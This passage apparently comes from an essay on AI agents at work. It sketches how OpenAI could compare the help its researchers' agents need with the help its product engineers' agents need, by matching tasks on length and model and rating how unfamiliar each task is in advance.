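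OpenAI could compare its researchers' tasks with its product engineers' tasks without recruiting anyone. It could run the classifier it uses for the researchers on both groups, then compare tasks of similar length that used the same model. It could also test for newness if somebody rated in advance how unfamiliar each task was. If researchers' agents needed more help than engineers' agents only on the unfamiliar tasks, newness would be a likely cause. If they needed more help on everything, the cause would have to be something else, such as harder systems or less patient users.
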